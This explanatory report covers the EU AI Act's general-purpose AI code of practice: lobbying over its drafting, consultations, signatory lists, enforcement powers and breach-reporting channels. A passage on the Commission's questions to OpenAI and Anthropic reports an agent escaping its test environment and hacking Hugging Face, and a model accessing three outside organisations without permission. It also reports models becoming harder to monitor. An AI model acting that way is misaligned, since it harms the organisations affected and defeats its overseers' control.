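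In March 2025, members of the European Parliament complained in a letter that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accused a small number of US companies of pressing the Commission to put their interests above those of the other participants. When the final text appeared, MEPs alleged that key passages on public transparency had disappeared at the last minute, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also complained to the European Ombudsman, alleging conflicts of interest at the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants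 influencing EU's AI Code*.

The evidence for unequal access is strong, since the Commission's own pages confirm the separate workshops. The evidence that access changed the text is weaker. The loss of the KPIs and the demotion of discrimination risks fit the critics' account, but experts trying to finish an overlong document could have made the same changes.

### Two later texts

The Commission has since worked on a second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. According to an answer in the Q&A on the GPAI code, that code covers information about models and their training data, while the newer one covers what people see when a system produces text, images or sound. The same answer calls the newer code both "transparent generative AI systems" and "transparency of AI-generated content", so it is worth searching for both names.

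The Commission approved the accompanying guidelines just over ten weeks after the draft and 13 days before the duties began to apply. The final GPAI code came 23 days before the duties it covers. Companies that wait for the final text will have very little time to act on it, so in practice they need to prepare from the drafts.

The guidelines on classifying high-risk systems have taken longer. In spring 2025 EU Reporter carried an announcement that the Commission would "soon" consult on them, and the consultation opened in June. The Commission missed the deadline of 2 February 2026 set by Article 6 of the Act, and the text it published during 2026 was a draft. The delay was less serious because the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules.

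### How to answer a consultation

1. **Find it early.** Subscribe to the portal's topic notifications, or check its Consultations page and news items regularly.
2. **Look for a second invitation.** In 2024 the call for participants closed more than three weeks before the consultation did. An organisation that answered only the consultation had no place in the working groups.
3. **Check the deadline again later.** There is no single standard period. The GPAI consultation was first due to close on 10 September 2024, after six weeks, as CEPIC noted at the time, but it stayed open until 18 September. Comments on drafts had shorter deadlines: two weeks for the first, almost four for the second (over Christmas) and 19 days for the third.
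4. **Read the whole EUSurvey form before starting.** Some questions are mandatory, and many offer fixed options that may not fit. Use the text boxes to explain an answer that a percentage would distort.
5. **Put the main argument in the form itself.** An attachment can add detail, but Veale's experience shows that attachments may be missing when the Commission releases a response.
6. **Assume that the answer may become public.** In the GPAI consultation, organisations could hide the name of the person who responded but not their own details, while individuals could ask for full anonymity. The Commission told everyone to leave out confidential information.
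7. **Keep a copy with the questions, and consider publishing it.** The official summary may contain only totals, and may come out after the final text.

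## Checking who has signed and what has been enforced

The portal is a good source for who has signed the GPAI code of practice, as long as readers keep track of dates, but a poor one for enforcement. Most enforcement news since August 2026 has come from speeches, spokespeople and the trade press.

### Signing the GPAI code

Any company that provides a GPAI model, or may do so in future, can sign the code. A senior executive, or someone else who can bind the company, signs a form and emails it to the AI Office. The European Commission set no deadline in its FAQ on signing, but asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025. It planned to publish the first list of signatories that day, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

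The main benefit of signing is that the Commission concentrates on whether a signatory follows the code when it checks compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. A company that does not sign has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are good enough, for instance by comparing them with the code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models.

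A company can withdraw from the code at any time. The FAQ does not specify a notice period or promise that withdrawals will be announced. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new version, so it may eventually matter which version a company has signed.

Companies can also leave out whole chapters, but they then lose the benefits for those subjects. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the *Safety and Security* chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

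The European Commission's page on the code, as stored on 9 September 2026, does not list Meta, Apple or the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot as signatories. This is strong evidence that they had not signed, but not proof, because the Commission lists only signatories that agree to be listed.

### The longer list for the second code

The code on marking and labelling AI-generated content has its own list of signatories, which began with more than 180 organisations. This list is much longer than the GPAI code's because far more organisations are eligible. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the labelling code is open to companies that provide generative AI systems or models, makers of watermarking and detection tools, and organisations that use AI professionally to make deepfakes or write text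 on matters of public interest.

The code has one section for providers and another for organisations that use the systems. Signatories can choose a section but not individual commitments, so anyone checking whether an organisation has signed should also check which section it signed. The first signatures were conditional on the Commission and the AI Board finding the code adequate. To withdraw, an organisation has to send a letter signed by an executive at the same level as the person who originally signed.

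### How the GPAI list changed

The European Commission's list of signatories to the GPAI code changes over time, so citing it without a date is risky. The earliest of four dated copies of the code's page is a PDF on a Chinese intellectual property website, which shows the list three days after the first publication date. The list was longest in the April 2026 copy and had shrunk by a quarter by 1 August.

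| Date of copy | End of the page's address | Full signatories | Changes since the previous copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | contents-code-gpai | 26 | |
| 17 April 2026 | contents-code-gpai | 28 | Added: Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa. Gone: Re-AuditIA |
| 1 August 2026 | contents-code-gpai | 21 | Added: AI Studio Delta. Gone: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
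| 9 September 2026 | gpai-code-practice | 21 | None |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are in all four copies, and none of the eight companies that disappeared is a well-known model developer. This makes it seem less likely that companies were abandoning the code just before enforcement began, as the totals could suggest.

The page gives no reason for the changes. A company whose name is missing may have withdrawn its signature, or it may have kept the signature and withdrawn its consent to appear on the list. A storage date shows only when someone saved a copy of the page, so the eight names could have disappeared at any time between 17 April and 1 August.

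To check a signature:

1. **Save a copy on the day.** It should show the page's address and the date, as the 2025 PDF does at the end.
2. **Cite the title and the date of the copy.** The title, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, stayed the same when the address changed.
3. **Search web archives under both addresses.** Someone who tried only the new one could miss the three older copies in the table.
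4. **Compare names as well as totals.** One arrival and one departure cancel out in a total, and a company that changes its name can look like both.
5. **Look for the company's own statement.** For example, OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* is a form that accepts complaints about its duties under the code's copyright chapter. This is good evidence that OpenAI still considers itself bound by that chapter.

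A second official list names the members of the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. It comes with the taskforce's rules of procedure. If a name is on only one of the lists, it is worth asking the company or the AI Office why.

### What the Commission can now do

The Commission can now restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it, as well as request information, evaluate models and require changes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

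The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), formally Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, sets out the detailed procedure and took effect on 10 August. The Commission can demand broad access, including to a model's source code, its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers that run it. It can also require a provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

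Under the regulation, the Commission can request information and evaluate models without opening proceedings that might lead to a fine. A headline about an EU "investigation" may therefore refer only to a request for information.

The European Commission says on the Service Desk that it prefers "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and plans to use the AI Office's formal powers where those are not enough. Even a complete list of formal steps would therefore leave out much of the supervision.

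### How each step became public

| Date in 2026 | Step | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin | Press release and the portal |
| 24 August | First requests for information | Press interview, then speeches |
| 9 October | Special meeting of the Scientific Panel | Speech and the portal |
| By 9 October | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Press reports |
| By 24 November | Further questions to both companies | Commission spokesperson, through the press |

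The European Commission's press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), clearly announces the start of enforcement, explains who enforces which rules, and links to the main guidelines and codes. Sources differ on the date of the announcement. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the press release to 30 July, while Agence Europe's *Implementation of European artificial intelligence legislation and new transparency requirements to begin* puts the announcement on 31 July.

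The first requests were much harder to follow. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, reports that the AI Office sent them on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". The public learned of them two days later from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Without naming companies, she said the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

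Euractiv also reported that more than 30 companies had received questions about copyright. The Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives the same number but describes the requests more generally. The two accounts are consistent if most of the companies had to answer only about copyright. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

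The copy of the portal's main AI Act page stored on 21 September describes the European Commission's powers but does not mention that the Commission had already used them.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The next requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

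On 9 October, *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Five days later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this as an investigation. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

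Virkkunen confirmed the requests in general terms in two speeches, which the Commission published in its press corner. She told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In Dublin on 14 October she again listed the subjects of the requests, including security and outside evaluation, but named no company. These accounts leave unclear whether the questions about the incidents reached OpenAI and Anthropic in August or in a later request.

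The portal contains little about these events. The European Commission's page *AI Act Scientific Panel*, updated on 5 November, notes that a special meeting on 9 October discussed models escaping human control. It does not mention the requests, although Virkkunen talked about them at that meeting.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in a press report that *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* summarises (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

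Both companies had signed the code in full, so signing does not protect a company from formal questions. The limits of the Commission's powers are less clear, because lawyers told the press that the Act's research exemption covers testing before release. None of these sources reports a fine, a recall or the opening of formal proceedings.

### What has to stay confidential

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the law to keep information confidential, to protect trade secrets, source code, the effective conduct of investigations, and public security. The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces this part of the Act in *CHAPTER IX*, though that copy's version of Article 72 predates the AI Omnibus.

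For formal proceedings, the implementing regulation also bars the Commission from publishing any part of a case document that contains trade secrets or other confidential information. The Commission can override a company's claim of confidentiality if there is a stronger interest in disclosure, but it must first warn the company, which has a week to object. Companies may also have to mark the confidential parts of a decision, which suggests the Commission expects to publish decisions with some passages removed.

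There are good reasons to keep the answers secret. The August requests asked how companies protect their models from theft, and a detailed public answer would help a thief. Providers might also share less in the informal dialogues if they expected everything to become public. Even naming a company that received a request can be sensitive, since many readers will take the request as a sign of guilt.

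But these reasons are much weaker for the basic facts of a request, such as its date, its subjects and the number of companies. Virkkunen gave most of these to a journalist within two days, so the Commission evidently did not consider them secret. Publishing them on the portal as well would have taken little work. It is odd that some of the fullest accounts of how a public authority uses its powers are currently available only to paying subscribers or members.

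Outsiders also need these facts to judge whether enforcement is working. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups and several researchers and MEPs asked the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' reports, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. Without a public record of the requests, it is hard to tell whether the Commission is doing either.

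A dated log on the portal, with the subject and legal basis of each request, would be a reasonable compromise. The Commission could add names when it opens formal proceedings and keep the answers confidential.

### The missing list of the most advanced models

In the copy of 21 September, the portal's AI Act page did not mention the list of GPAI models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires. The list may be elsewhere, but readers should be able to find it from the main page. The Commission should have most of the information it needs for the list, since providers must notify it of these models.

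The signatory list cannot be used to identify systemic-risk models, because it names companies instead of models and leaves out companies that did not sign. Companies with no systemic-risk models may also sign the *Safety and Security* chapter, so a signature does not show that a company has any.

### Reporting a possible breach

The portal has three channels for reporting breaches of the Act, and it is easy to pick the wrong one.

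| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | GPAI models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes, if they wish |
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that only the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on another provider's model | That provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |

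Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use the whistleblower tool, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page explains that they can write in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. The tool opened in November 2025, but legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) pointed out. Anonymity was therefore especially important for the first eight months.

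People who use the complaint tool receive a reference number. If the matter belongs to a national authority, the AI Office may pass it on with the complainant's consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* page. Companies that use the downstream channel must email a form with reasons and, if possible, evidence, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). If the Commission opens proceedings because of such a complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing them without a decision on a fine.

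This leaves a gap for the public. A photographer who thinks a GPAI provider has broken the Act's copyright rules cannot use the complaint tool, because it excludes Articles 53 to 55. The other two channels are open only to insiders and to companies that build on the model. If the provider has signed the code's copyright chapter, the photographer can complain to it directly, for instance through OpenAI's form.

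The AI Office keeps all these reports confidential. None of the three pages gives the number of reports received or describes any outcome. Annual totals of reports and outcomes would show whether people use the tools and whether the AI Office acts on what they report, without identifying anyone.
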